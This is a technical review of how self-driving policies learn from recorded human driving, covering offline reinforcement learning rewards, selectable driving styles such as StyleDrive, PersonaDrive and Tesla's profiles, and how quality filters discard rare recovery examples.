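Selim and colleagues argue that ordinary offline reinforcement learning overlooks a problem that Waymo's raters also face: the recorded traffic may not fit an action that the driver didn't take. Keeping the policy close to human behaviour doesn't prevent this, because the new action can be perfectly normal in itself. They measure the mismatch as

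$$\Delta_I = \log \frac{p(\text{others' movements} \mid s, \text{human's trajectory})}{p(\text{others' movements} \mid s, \text{new trajectory})}.$$

Estimating these probabilities directly is very difficult, so the method instead trains two classifiers to distinguish recorded trajectories from the policy's. Only one classifier takes the surrounding traffic as input, so the difference between their scores isolates the part that depends on traffic. Training then penalises trajectories with a large $\Delta_I$.

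The improved version was best in five of the six tests and scored 72.9 on the hard reactive scenes. The averages come from ten training checkpoints, so they don't show how much the results would vary with a new training run. Selim and colleagues also drove a full-size truck with the policy on a snow-covered test track, including while another vehicle overtook it, but they report no measurements from those drives.

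nuPlan's reactive traffic is itself simplified. *nuPlan-R* (2025) found that some rule-based planners may benefit from this, since their advantage didn't carry over to more realistic traffic, where learned planners improved. The gains of learned planners are therefore probably not just a product of the simple traffic.

### Adding the failures that logs lack

Several recent planners learn from failures generated in simulation. In *RAPiD*, Reddy, Barua and colleagues (2026) trained a value function by implicit Q-learning on an equal mixture of human trajectories and trajectories from an existing planner. A rule-based scorer supplied the reward for both. The value function therefore learned from the planner's mistakes as well as from the humans' mostly good driving. When the car drives, a faster copy of the planner proposes several trajectories and the value function picks one. The complete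 system takes 18 milliseconds per plan instead of 101, with similar scores on nuPlan, so the main gain was speed.

In *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (2026), one part of the planner imitates the human trajectory. Another part creates variations of that trajectory with different intentions, runs them in the NAVSIM simulator and learns from how each one scores relative to the others. This method compares alternatives in the same scene rather than different drivers, so it works even if every recorded driver did the same thing. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) describes a planner that drives in nuPlan and learns corrections for the situations where it went wrong but could still have recovered. The corrections raised a mediocre planner to first or second place among the learned planners compared.

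Even simulated driving is mostly routine. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains a policy among copies of itself and picks training segments with probability proportional to $|A|^{0.85}$, where $A$ is the advantage, or how much better or worse an action turned out than expected. The policy therefore trains more often on near-collisions and recoveries, whether it handled them well or badly. This is safe in reinforcement learning, which makes bad actions less likely, but the same sampling in behaviour cloning would teach the policy to imitate those actions.

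### What the rewards contain

All these methods depend on a reward that somebody wrote.

| Reward | Terms |
|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Closeness to other vehicles; closeness to the road edge |
| Guillen-Perez | Speed along the route and staying on it (weight 2); time to collision with a vehicle ahead, if under 2.5 seconds (5); acceleration and turning (3) |
| Reddy and colleagues | Collisions; staying on the drivable area; time to collision; comfort; speed limits; progress; closeness to the vehicle ahead |
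| *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* | Safety; staying on the drivable area; efficiency; comfort |

Some terms depend on the recorded driver. Guillen-Perez takes the route from the path the human drove, so the reward for following it partly rewards imitation. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) shows that a benchmark with such terms gives different scores to two policies that drive equally well if one resembles the recorded driver more.

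The other reward terms matter a lot when a car runs an amber light, because the danger comes mainly from the side and Guillen-Perez's time to collision counts only vehicles ahead. The reward has no term for traffic lights, although the network receives their colour as input.

It also limits the cost of a crash. Guillen-Perez squeezes the reward at each step to between −1 and 1, with ten steps a second, and makes each later step count 5% less than the one before. Even the worst possible future therefore has a return of only −20. Suppose a moving car earns $m$ per step and a waiting car earns nothing. Running the light then has an expected return of at least

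$$0.999 \times 20m - 0.001 \times 20 = 19.98m - 0.02,$$

and waiting 20 seconds has a return of almost zero. Running the light is better whenever $m$ is above about 0.001, a thousandth of the maximum. A perfect value function would accept the one-in-1,000 crash, because this reward cannot make a crash expensive enough. CQL might still stop at the light if hardly anyone in the log ran it, but then it would be relying on the drivers and not on the reward.

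Lu and colleagues' reward gives nothing for saving time, so it doesn't encourage their policy to run a red light more often than people do. However, the policy also covers less distance. They found that adding a small reward for progress recovered much of that distance without major harm to safety, while a large one made the policy worse. Whoever sets the size of that reward decides how much danger to accept in order to save time.

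## Policies with selectable driving styles

A developer can let the person in the car decide part of the trade-off between danger and travel time. The policy learns from clips with labels such as "aggressive" or "conservative", and the driver or passenger picks a label for the trip. This conditions the policy on style instead of quality.

A *driving style* is one of several acceptable ways of driving. Someone who changes lanes twice on the way to work and someone who does it ten times can both be good drivers. A *defect*, such as running red lights, is unacceptable under any label.

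Unlike filtering, labelling clips by style keeps bad driving in the training data and lets people ask for it. Suppose 3% of clips show a dangerously short following distance, and labelling software puts all of them among the 11% of clips it calls aggressive. A policy that imitates all the clips without labels would follow too closely 3% of the time. A policy conditioned on the labels would do so about 27% of the time under "aggressive" and never under the other labels. Isolating the behavior this way is useful if the developer never offers the aggressive label to customers, but dangerous if the developer sells it as a sporty mode.

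### Rolling stops, following distance and speeding

In 2021, version 10.3 of Tesla's FSD Beta software introduced three profiles called Chill, Average and Assertive, which changed the car's following distance and acceleration, according to Not a Tesla App. InsideEVs reports that Average and Assertive also allowed rolling stops, which are illegal. After American regulators obtained a recall over rolling stops in 2022, Tesla trained the system to obey stop signs, although human drivers hadn't changed their behavior.

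Following distance is harder to divide into safety and style because it varies continuously. On a dry road, gaps of two and three seconds are both reasonable, but half a second is not. The developer has to set a minimum between half a second and two seconds, and can then treat longer gaps as style. Tesla's Safety Score and Mobileye's formula are two possible starting points for setting that minimum.

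Traffic on many roads exceeds the speed limit. There is a decent argument for keeping up with other cars on an open motorway, but the same argument is very weak outside a school. Whether mild speeding can count as a driving style therefore depends on the road, so a single style label for the whole trip is not enough.

### How labels reach the policy

Software can label the driving style in a clip from the recorded speed, acceleration and distance to other cars. This takes little compute but doesn't account for why the driver moved that way. A vision-language model can use the video to assess whether the driver seems cautious. People can also choose the clips, as they did for Li Auto's aggressive planner.

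The driver's identity can also serve as the label. *PersonaDrive* (Srewa, Iddamsetty and colleagues, 2026) describes MAVERIC, which learns a short list of numbers for each person from their driving and a questionnaire. The paper also describes D³-MoE, which creates its own examples by editing expert trajectories to be faster or slower.

The simplest way to give the policy a style label is to add it as an extra input. With three styles, for example, the label can be three numbers, with a 1 for the chosen style and a 0 for each of the others. Alternatively, the developer can retrieve clips in the chosen style that resemble the current situation and show them to the policy as examples.

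A third method, *guidance*, works with policies that build a trajectory gradually out of random noise. It exaggerates the difference that the label makes while the policy generates the trajectory. In the earlier notation, where $P(c \mid s,a)$ is the probability that an action earns label $c$, guidance aims for

$$\pi_\gamma(a \mid s) \propto \pi_h(a \mid s)\,P(c \mid s,a)^\gamma.$$

With $\gamma = 1$, guidance is the same as ordinary conditioning. In the merge example, a policy conditioned on "rough" then goes 70% of the time and waits otherwise, as drivers did in the rough clips. It goes 89% of the time with $\gamma = 2$ and 97% with $\gamma = 3$. Guidance can therefore produce driving more extreme than the clips that define the style.

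### StyleDrive

Hao, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *StyleDrive*, labelled nearly 30,000 real clips from OpenScene, a dataset of more than 16 drivers in Singapore and the United States. Their procedure has five steps:

1. A detailed map sorts each clip into one of 11 kinds of scene, such as lane following, lane changes or crosswalks.
2. A vision-language model identifies what else is happening, such as whether there is a car ahead or a pedestrian near the crosswalk.
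3. Rules assign a style from speed, acceleration and safety margins. The thresholds depend on how people in the dataset drove in that kind of scene.
4. The vision-language model judges the style separately.
5. The clip is aggressive if either the rules or the model call it aggressive, conservative only if both call it conservative, and otherwise normal. People check difficult cases.

The last step makes mistaken "aggressive" labels much more likely than mistaken "conservative" ones. If the rules and the model each wrongly call 5% of normal clips aggressive and 5% conservative, and their mistakes are independent, nearly 10% of normal clips end up labeled aggressive but only 0.25% end up labeled conservative. In the real dataset, 10.8% of lane-following clips are labeled aggressive and 4.1% are labeled conservative.

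Some of the rules are also crude. At a crosswalk, one rule labels any accelerating driver aggressive unless the average speed is very low, for example below 2 m/s. A driver who has waited for a pedestrian and then pulls away at 1.5 m/s² averages 3 m/s over the next four seconds, so the rule labels that driver aggressive.

Hao and colleagues then added the labels to four existing planners and tested them on an adapted version of the NAVSIM benchmark. Collisions and leaving the road count the same for every style, but three other measures change:

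- **Comfort.** The limits on acceleration and jerk are 20% looser for aggressive clips and 20% tighter for conservative ones.
- **Time to collision.** The minimum is 0.8 seconds for aggressive clips, 1.0 for normal and 1.2 for conservative ones.
- **Progress.** The planner should travel as far in four seconds as the human did.

The progress score is

$$S = \max\!\left(1 - 1.2\left(\frac{d - d_h}{r}\right)^2,\ 0\right),$$

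where $d$ and $d_h$ are the distances that the planner and the human cover, and $r$ is a tolerance of 3 to 7 m that grows with $d_h$. If the human covers 40 m, a planner that covers 45 m scores 0.39 and one that covers 47 m scores nothing.

The limits on time to collision make a safety margin a matter of passenger preference. At 50 km/h, a car 0.8 seconds from a stopped vehicle is 11 m away but needs 12 m to stop, even if it brakes instantly at 8 m/s². A margin that short is a defect whatever the passenger prefers, because it can leave swerving as the only way to avoid a crash.

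| Planner | Score without labels | Score with labels | Distance from human path, without | Distance from human path, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-MLP | 63.72 | 60.02 | 1.382 | 1.354 |
| TransFuser | 78.12 | 81.09 | 1.032 | 1.006 |
| WoTE | 79.56 | 81.38 | 1.506 | 1.412 |
| DiffusionDrive | 79.33 | 84.10 | 1.167 | 1.001 |

Style labels raised the scores of three planners and lowered that of AD-MLP, which uses no cameras or other sensors to perceive its surroundings. With labels, all four planners came closer to the human driver's path. But each planner received the clip's own label, which depends partly on the movement the planner has to predict. An "aggressive" label hints that the human is about to drive fast, so it should reduce the error even if drivers have no consistent style.

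However, the hint explains little of the rise in DiffusionDrive's score. When Hao and colleagues gave the planner the same label in every scene, it scored 83.90 with "conservative", 83.52 with "normal" and 83.04 with "aggressive", so at least three quarters of the 4.77-point gain remained. Labels may have helped during training by separating clips in which people acted differently in similar situations. But the version with labels also had extra network layers, which could account for some of the gain. Training the same network with random labels would separate the two explanations.

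The labels changed how DiffusionDrive drove. Switching from "conservative" to "aggressive" raised its progress score from 81.36 to 84.01 and lowered its time-to-collision score from 94.98 to 92.01. The switch also increased the points it lost for collisions by about half, from 1.77 to 2.62, so the label affected safety as well as driving style.

### Labels that describe the road

A style label can also carry information about the situation. In StyleDrive, 32.4% of lane changes are labelled aggressive, compared with 10.8% of lane-following clips. The share is 37.3% on roads inside places such as hospitals and hotels, and zero in car parks. If a log with 90% lane following and 10% lane changes had the same shares of each style, lane changes would make up about 25% of the aggressive clips and 26% of the conservative ones, but only 7% of the normal ones. A network could learn to associate both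 aggressive and conservative driving with changing lanes.

Sorting clips by scene reduces the problem, but only for differences the sorting accounts for. StyleDrive's lane-following rules use the distance to the car ahead and whether the road curves, but the listed conditions don't include the speed limit. Suppose that 80% of the clips on straight, empty roads come from streets with a 50 km/h limit and the rest from 80 km/h roads, and that everybody drives exactly at the limit. A rule that labels the fastest clips aggressive would then label only clips from the 80 km/h roads, even though no driver is more aggressive than any other.

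A passenger may ask for "aggressive" driving on a 50 km/h street, but no clip from such a street has that label. The formula for conditioning is undefined in this case, so the network has to extrapolate and may well treat "aggressive" as an instruction to drive at 80 km/h.

Labeling demonstrations by driver can also confuse a driver's style with the conditions they drive in. Someone who drives mostly on crowded city streets leaves shorter gaps to the car ahead than someone who drives in the country, and a policy that imitates the city driver may leave the same short gaps on quiet country roads. Ideally, the demonstrations would show the same people driving the same roads in several styles.

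### PersonaDrive

Srewa and colleagues had fifteen licensed, non-professional drivers use a steering wheel and pedals to drive routes in the CARLA simulator. They drove each route three times in random order, with conservative, neutral, and aggressive instructions. The conservative instruction was to aim for 10–15 mph on streets and 25–35 mph on the highway, and to yield whenever possible. The neutral instruction was to obey traffic laws and drive safely at a reasonable speed. The aggressive instruction was to tailgate, cut off merging vehicles, and drive as fast as possible without crashing.

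People averaged 9.8 mph when told to drive conservatively, 13.2 mph in the neutral drives and 17.5 mph in the aggressive ones. Differences between drivers or routes can't explain this. The drivers still met somewhat different situations, but because of the instruction rather than the choice of road. They were stationary 19.8% of the time in the aggressive drives and 14.6% in the conservative ones.

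Tailgating and cutting people off are defects, and driving 25 mph on a highway can be one too. Including such driving is reasonable for Srewa and colleagues, because they want varied traffic for simulators and a self-driving car has to cope with bad drivers. It would be a poor way to collect data for a "sporty" mode in a real car.

PersonaDrive learns these styles by retrieval. It stores the recordings in three databases, one for each instruction. At every step, a small network searches the chosen database for the two moments most similar to the current camera image, speed and route command. The driving model receives both examples, including the path the human took after each one, and predicts its own path. Only the database being searched changes from one style to another.

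The table compares PersonaDrive with three other systems on Bench2Drive. SimLingo receives the name of the style as text, and the StyleDrive-like system receives a label. Drive My Way uses reinforcement learning, with a language model to set the importance of safety, efficiency and comfort for each style. The Driving Score combines route completion with penalties for infractions such as collisions and running red lights.

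| System | Speed, conservative | Speed, aggressive | Change in speed | Change in comfort | Driving Score, conservative | Driving Score, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 7.21 m/s | 7.66 m/s | +6.2% | −31.0% | 78.18 | 78.56 |
| StyleDrive-like | 6.82 m/s | 7.23 m/s | +6.0% | −29.1% | 77.02 | 75.68 |
| Drive My Way | 6.18 m/s | 7.72 m/s | +24.9% | −37.6% | 82.72 | 79.50 |
| PersonaDrive | 5.05 m/s | 6.05 m/s | +19.8% | −15.7% | 89.62 | 88.69 |

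PersonaDrive's acceleration also rose by 24.9% from conservative to aggressive, compared with 14.3% for Drive My Way. Its Driving Score was the highest in every style. Slower driving alone doesn't explain its higher scores, because PersonaDrive's aggressive version scored 88.69 and Drive My Way's conservative version 82.72 at nearly the same speed.

"Aggressive" means something different in each system. PersonaDrive's aggressive version is slower than every other system's conservative version. PersonaDrive also reproduces only part of the difference between the human styles, in which people drove 79% faster when told to drive aggressively than when told to drive conservatively. One possible reason is that the model also trained on a rule-based driver with no style. The human recordings total only about two hours.

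The results also don't establish whether the aggressive version tailgates as the human drivers did, because Srewa and colleagues report speed, acceleration, comfort and infractions, but not following distance. A policy that drives unpleasantly but never quite causes a crash can still get a high Driving Score.

### Tesla's speed profiles

Tesla currently offers five driving profiles. Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026) dates the Sloth profile to version 14.1 in October 2025 and Mad Max to version 14.1.2 shortly afterwards. Tesla's owner's manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, describes all five.

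| Profile | How the car drives |
|---|---|
| Sloth (default) | Under the speed limit |
| Chill | In slower lanes, with few lane changes |
| Standard | At normal speed, adjusting to the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | Faster, with more frequent lane changes |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry, with more frequent lane changes |

Only the description of the Sloth profile mentions the speed limit. "Normal speed" in the Standard profile can be well above the limit. TechRadar's *'I wasn't driving. I had Autopilot on'* describes how an Electrek writer got a speeding ticket after his car reached 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone while using Standard.

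Tesla drivers could previously choose speed and driving style separately. An older edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* lists Chill, Standard and Hurry alongside a setting for how far the car may exceed the speed limit. Version 14 combined the two choices. "The more assertive the profile, the higher the max speed", according to the release notes reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*. No profile therefore suits someone who wants frequent overtaking but no speeding.

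Many Tesla owners dislike no longer being able to set a maximum speed in FSD. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026), they argue that the profile should control the manner of driving and the driver should control the speed. Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, called a user-set maximum speed an "anti pattern", and Tesla has no plans to restore it. According to the report, the profiles also change between updates. Some owners find Standard too fast, while others find that even Mad Max sometimes drives below the limit.

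Tesla describes how the profiles behave but not how they are implemented. A profile may be a label that the network receives, as in StyleDrive. If so, each round of training could slightly change how the network responds to the label, which would explain why the profiles change between updates. Engineers could also cause such changes by adjusting a speed cap or other hand-written rules.

### The regulator and Mad Max

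In October 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla for information about its Mad Max driving mode after drivers reported on social media that it could exceed speed limits. The agency said the human driver is "fully responsible" for obeying traffic laws (Shepardson, 2025). Tesla did not immediately comment, but reposted a description of the mode as weaving "through traffic at an incredible pace".

NHTSA had already opened an investigation that month into traffic violations by FSD, covering 2.9 million cars. In December it sent detailed questions, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), about red lights, driving on the wrong side of the road, improper use of lanes, and railway crossings. The letter doesn't mention speed profiles or list speeding among the violations. NHTSA asks for 33 details about each incident, including the car's speed when it first warned the driver, but not for the selected profile.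 Without that, it's hard to tell whether cars run more red lights in the more aggressive profiles.

NHTSA later extended Tesla's deadline to 23 February 2026, according to Ott's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*. It also upgraded an FSD investigation in 2026, but that one was separate and concerned poor visibility, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. The agency does not seem to have published any conclusion about Mad Max.

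On 9 October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The evidence so far is thin, since the petitioner supplied three links to videos and NHTSA lists no crashes. But the case raises a question that the profiles avoid, which is who is responsible for a car's speed when it has no driver. With a supervised system, the agency can hold the driver responsible.

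### What passengers want and what others need

There is a good case for letting people choose a driving style, because a passenger who gets carsick and one who is late for a train want different things. 凤凰网 reports that unsuitable speed is a common reason for Tesla owners to take over from FSD. It also reports that Tesla has shifted from reducing takeovers in general towards training the car to match its occupants' preferences.

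Recorded driving is an imperfect guide to how people like to be driven, because it shows only how they drive. Drive My Way therefore also uses a questionnaire, according to Srewa and colleagues. Takeovers are more direct evidence of these preferences, but like star ratings, they come only from people inside the car, whose interests can conflict with those of people outside it, such as cyclists.

On one of PersonaDrive's test routes, the car comes up behind a cyclist. The conservative version of the policy follows at 1–3 m/s until the lane ahead is clear. The aggressive version immediately moves into the oncoming lane and passes at almost 19 m/s (68 km/h). This saves the passenger time but puts much of the risk on the cyclist and any oncoming driver.

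The conflict also occurs on real roads. A Belgian road-safety group tested Tesla's Full Self-Driving around Brussels. The car exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones tested and tried to pass cyclists illegally (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes*).

If a car drives at 40 km/h in such a zone instead of 30, its passenger saves 30 seconds per kilometre. If a child steps out and the car starts braking at 8 m/s² one second later, it stops within 12.7 m from 30 km/h, but from 40 km/h it is still travelling at about 36 km/h after that distance.

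Passengers can reasonably choose how briskly the car pulls away from a light, or how often it changes lanes when there is plenty of room. The case for letting them choose is much weaker when the choice puts other people at risk. To keep passengers from selecting dangerous driving, a developer can remove dangerous clips before labelling the rest by style, and enforce the same limits on speed and distance for every style.

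## How filtering for quality loses rare and recovery situations

Filters that remove dangerous clips also remove the ones in which a driver gets out of danger. *Recovery* is driving that returns a car to a normal situation after an error or danger, and quality filters tend to remove a larger share of it than of ordinary driving. For example, someone who drifts towards the kerb and steers back has driven badly, but a policy that drifts needs an example of steering back.

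Policies need examples of recovery because their own errors take them into unfamiliar situations, a problem called covariate shift. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that the demonstrator may have met some of these situations "only due to imperfections in the demonstrations". A filter that removes the imperfections also removes those situations.

Selecting careful drivers loses rare and recovery situations because these drivers seldom get into danger. In the 100-Car Study, the least safe drivers had about 34 times as many at-fault crashes and near-crashes per mile as the safest. Filtering by event removes recoveries directly, since getting out of danger often takes the hard braking or sudden steering that Li Auto counted against the owners of its cars. Rule-based quality scores can also exclude recoveries. Xu and colleagues, who built Waymo's WOD-E2E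 dataset, observe that a common benchmark score heavily penalises leaving the road, although a car may reasonably do so to avoid an emergency.

Filters sometimes discard situations by accident. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* describes a filter that keeps a quarter-second of driving only if at least 60% of its frames steer in the same direction. The filter was meant to make the test results easier to interpret, but it also removed some of the moments when the car starts to turn.

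Even unfiltered logs contain little dangerous driving. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that safety-critical interactions make up less than 0.03% of driving time. It also describes a test in which cut-ins, sudden lane changes and similar hazards raised planners' collision rates by up to 26 times compared with an ordinary benchmark.

### What a hard-braking filter leaves

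Suppose 100 of a million clips show recoveries. A filter that removes clips with hard braking would drop 10% of the ordinary clips but 80 of the 100 recoveries, because the driver had to brake hard in those 80.

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery clips | 100 | 20 |
| Ordinary clips | 999,900 | 899,910 |
| Share of recoveries | 0.0100% | 0.0022% |

The share of recoveries falls 4.5-fold. A developer can restore it by giving each remaining recovery 4.5 times the weight, but reweighting cannot replace the 80 missing clips. If the original 100 clips showed 25 kinds of recovery, with four clips of each, a filter that drops 80 at random removes every example of about ten kinds.

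A large fleet can make up for the missing clips. If Li Auto's 24,000 chosen owners each drove 10,000 miles a year and had 63 at-fault crashes and near-crashes per million miles, the rate for the safest drivers in the 100-Car Study, they would have about 15,000 a year. Li Auto could collect those clips separately and give them more weight. A company with 600 chosen drivers would get fewer than 400 clips a year at the same mileage and rate.

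### Mobileye's bound on learning rare situations

Calculating how much the smaller share slows training is harder. In May 2026 Mobileye published an estimate for networks that learn from one example at a time. Suppose a rare situation makes up a share $p$ of the examples. After $T$ training steps, the network has seen it about $pT$ times. Each time, training pushed the network in the right direction, and these pushes together make up the signal.

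The noise comes from all the other steps. Common situations often have several correct actions, but each clip shows only one of them. Even a network that already gives every correct action the right probability is therefore pushed towards one action by one clip and towards another by the next. These pushes average zero, but their sum wanders like a random walk, so it grows with $\sqrt{T}$. If the input has $d$ dimensions, only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of each push affects what the network has learned about the rare situation. The ratio of signal to noise is then about

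$$\frac{pT}{\sqrt{T/d}} = p\sqrt{Td}.$$

The network learns the rare situation reliably only once this ratio reaches about one, which requires

$$T \gtrsim \frac{1}{d\,p^2}.$$

The number of steps needed therefore grows with the square of the situation's rarity. When the filter in the example cuts the share of recoveries by a factor of 4.5, the network needs about 20 times as many steps to learn them.

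Mobileye also estimates how long it takes to learn a range of rare situations. It assumes that the frequency of the $r$-th most common one is proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, so with a smaller $\beta$, very rare situations make up more of all driving. Halving the share of driving that the network hasn't yet learned takes 16 times as many steps if $\beta$ is 2, and 1,024 times as many if $\beta$ is 1.25.

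Mobileye derives all this for a small synthetic model, a network with one hidden layer. In the model, 90% of the examples are noisy copies of one common input that has two equally correct labels. The rest are many different rare inputs, each with one correct label. The derivation is a scaling argument rather than a full proof, and Mobileye only conjectures that deep networks do even worse. The 20-fold figure is therefore a rough indication of what could happen in a real driving network.

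The figure also leaves out a benefit of filtering: the noise falls if the remaining drivers act more consistently in common situations. In the earlier merge example, filtering changed the split between waiting and going from 60/40 to 80/20, which reduces the variance of the choice by a third. If the variance fell by that much in every common situation, the network would need about 13.5 times as many steps instead of 20.

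However, the synthetic model understates how hard recoveries are to learn, because each rare input is identical every time it appears. Real recoveries differ in speed, road and surrounding traffic, so a network has to generalise from a few varied examples.

### Evidence that abrupt driving can teach more

No published experiment seems to have removed hard-braking clips from a fleet's log of human driving and measured how well a policy trained on the remaining clips recovers. The nearest evidence comes from simulators.

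*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger et al., 2024) compared two versions of a rule-based demonstrator in CARLA. The original slowed down early for pedestrians, even when a parked vehicle still hid them. The adjusted version braked later and harder, when the pedestrian was easier to see, and stopped about four metres away. Both versions hit pedestrians equally rarely, but networks trained on the adjusted version hit about a quarter as many as networks trained on the original. A filter against hard braking would have favoured the original's demonstrations, even though they produced the worse networks.

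Zimmerlin and colleagues think the late braking helped because the reason for braking was visible to the network. They also describe a failure consistent with the lack of recovery examples. At night, one of their networks didn't brake in time for a pedestrian who became visible only in the headlights. The demonstrator would have braked earlier, so the network had probably never learned what to do when a pedestrian suddenly appears close ahead.

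A student policy doesn't always learn better from a demonstrator that brakes late. Nguyen and colleagues improved their student by making a similar demonstrator more cautious at night and in rain. In both experiments, the changes made the demonstrator's actions better suited to what the student could see.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that a network trained without recovery examples can learn a poor way of returning to its route. Their demonstrator stayed on its route, so the demonstrations didn't show how to return to it. The network instead learned to steer towards the next navigation point, which brings the car back but can also take it straight into an obstacle. After the researchers changed the network to rely less on that point, infractions generally fell, but the car left its route more often.

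Another approach is to train more often on difficult moments. *Mining the Long Tail* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) used conservative Q-learning to train several policies on more than 100,000 recorded scenes from Waymo. One policy was trained on every moment equally often, while the others were trained more often on moments with high difficulty scores. One score used rules and was higher for sudden changes in acceleration, converging vehicles and closeness to the road edge. Another was higher when five cloned policies, each trained on a different 80% of the data, disagreed on the action to take.

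| Moments drawn more often | Collisions | Success | Maximum jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 63.5% | 8.11 m/s³ |
| High rule-based score | 8.0% | 74.5% | 7.60 m/s³ |
| Rare human actions | 6.5% | 79.5% | 7.40 m/s³ |
| Disagreement between clones | 5.5% | 81.0% | 7.25 m/s³ |

The policies trained more often on abrupt driving crashed less and drove more smoothly. But this is weak evidence about imitation, because behaviour cloning would also copy any bad driving in those moments. In Guillen-Perez's other study, conservative Q-learning without any special sampling collided in 4.1% of scenes, fewer than any policy in the table. The network and the reward may therefore matter more than the sampling. The rates in the table are also all multiples of 0.5%, which suggests either rounding or a smaller test than the 1,000 scenes reported.

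### Filters that do no harm

Removing half the data can be harmless if the filter removes repetition. Zimmerlin and colleagues kept every frame in which the demonstrator's target speed changed by more than 0.1 m/s or its path turned by more than half a degree, plus a random 14% of the other frames. This left 51% of the data, so they doubled the number of passes through it to keep the amount of training similar. The score on a secret set of very long test routes was 5.6 with the filter and 5.2 without it.

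That small gain may be chance, but the filter clearly did no serious damage. It is almost the opposite of a smoothness filter, since it keeps the moments when the driver reacts and drops most of the steady driving.

Giving more weight to rare *actions* worked less well for them. Their demonstrator's most common target speed was zero, mostly because it often waited at red lights, so weighting each speed by its rarity gave braking the lowest weight. Stopping for a pedestrian got the same low weight, because it has the same target speed as waiting at a light. Removing the weights raised the driving score from 82 to 85. A developer who wants to emphasize emergency stops in training has to identify the emergencies, because the action alone doesn't distinguish them from routine stops.

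A policy may also learn some recovery from good driving. The policy in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* trained on about 3.3 hours of driving by the simulator's autopilot, and it sometimes returned to its lane after large deviations, though nobody measured how often. Each recording started with the car up to 25 cm and 3 degrees out of position, so the data contained small corrections.

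For robot arms, filtering helped in some of the CUPID and DemInf experiments and not in others. Filtering should be safest when the remaining data still cover the situations the policy's own actions lead to.

### Masking the error and keeping the recovery

A clip can contain a bad mistake followed by an excellent recovery, so a single grade for the whole clip is misleading. The table shows three ways to weight a 30-second clip.

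| Seconds | What the driver does | Keep the clip | Drop the clip | Mask the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–8 | Drives normally | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8–10 | Looks at a phone and drifts towards the kerb | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10–13 | Notices, brakes and steers back | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 13–30 | Drives normally | 1 | 0 | 1 |

*Masking* sets the weight of the faulty moments to zero. The policy then doesn't learn to drift, but it still learns how to respond when the car is heading for the kerb.

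If masking isn't possible, whether to keep or drop such clips depends on how often the policy makes errors of its own. Suppose a policy trained with the recoveries fails to recover from 10% of its errors, and one trained without them fails to recover from 50%. Dropping the clips stops the policy from copying the drivers' errors, but the policy becomes safer only if its own errors are less than a quarter as frequent as the copied ones would be. If the two kinds of error are equally frequent, dropping the clips leads to 2.5 times as many unrecovered errors as keeping them whole, while masking leads to half as many.

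Finding where the error begins is difficult. A driver who brakes hard at second 10 may have been following too closely since second 2. Masking only the last second before the braking would leave seven seconds of tailgating in the training data.

TakeVLA, a driving system in another paper, *Learning from Mistakes*, uses a one-second mask. Its network drives in CARLA while a rule-based expert monitors it and takes over for 2.5 seconds if, for example, the expert predicts a collision within one second. Training ignores the network's driving in the second before each takeover but keeps the camera images. The network learns to turn these images into a warning, such as "Stop now to avoid a collision", which then influences the planned movement.

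Adding these moments raised the average time to collision from 7.53 to 7.99 seconds and the driving score from 86.73 to 87.25. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of masking, because the warnings also added new information. The right length for a mask is unclear too, since *Improving While Deployed* treats the six seconds before a takeover as bad driving.

### A minimum share for rare situations

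A developer can also set a quota that reserves a minimum share of the training examples for rare situations. TakeVLA's training set had 3.1 million ordinary frames, and each round of driving added about 50,000 frames from just before and during takeovers. Without a quota, these takeover frames would make up 1.6% of the examples. Raising their share to 20% gave the best driving score, and meant drawing each takeover frame about 15 times as often as an ordinary one. Above 20%, the score gradually fell, and was lowest when the network trained on takeovers alone.

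The best quota for a fleet log could be quite different from TakeVLA's, because TakeVLA could generate new takeovers in every round. In the hard-braking example, only 20 recovery clips are left after filtering. If the developer wants recoveries to make up 1% of a million training examples, the network trains on each of those clips 500 times and may memorise them. With all 100 original clips, it would train on each one 100 times. A quota is therefore more useful if the developer sets the recoveries aside before filtering for quality.

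### Relabelling and perturbing good driving

A developer can replace a bad action with a better one instead of ignoring it. DAgger gets the better action from an expert, but *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) points out that the need for manual labels limits how far this can scale. Its method lets a trajectory-prediction model drift away from the recording and then trains it to match what the recorded driver did next. This needs no new labels, but the recorded driver was in a different place, so if the car has drifted behind a parked van, the recorded path may lead straight through the van.

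Developers can also create recovery examples without bad drivers, by adding small deviations to good driving. According to *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, NVIDIA's PilotNet (2016) trained on shifted and rotated camera images so that it would learn to correct its position. DART, a later method, adds noise to the expert's driving during recording, so the expert has to demonstrate corrections. Waymo's ChauffeurNet also trained on synthetic perturbations.

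The correction has to be physically possible. If a developer shifts the car half a metre to the left but keeps the whole recorded path as the target, the car would have to jump half a metre sideways at once. Park and Lee (2026), in *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?*, avoid this problem for robot arms by training only the later part of the planned movement to match the demonstration. The policy can take any route back to the demonstrated path. They report better recovery from disturbances across 51 simulated tasks with three types of policy, without new demonstrations.

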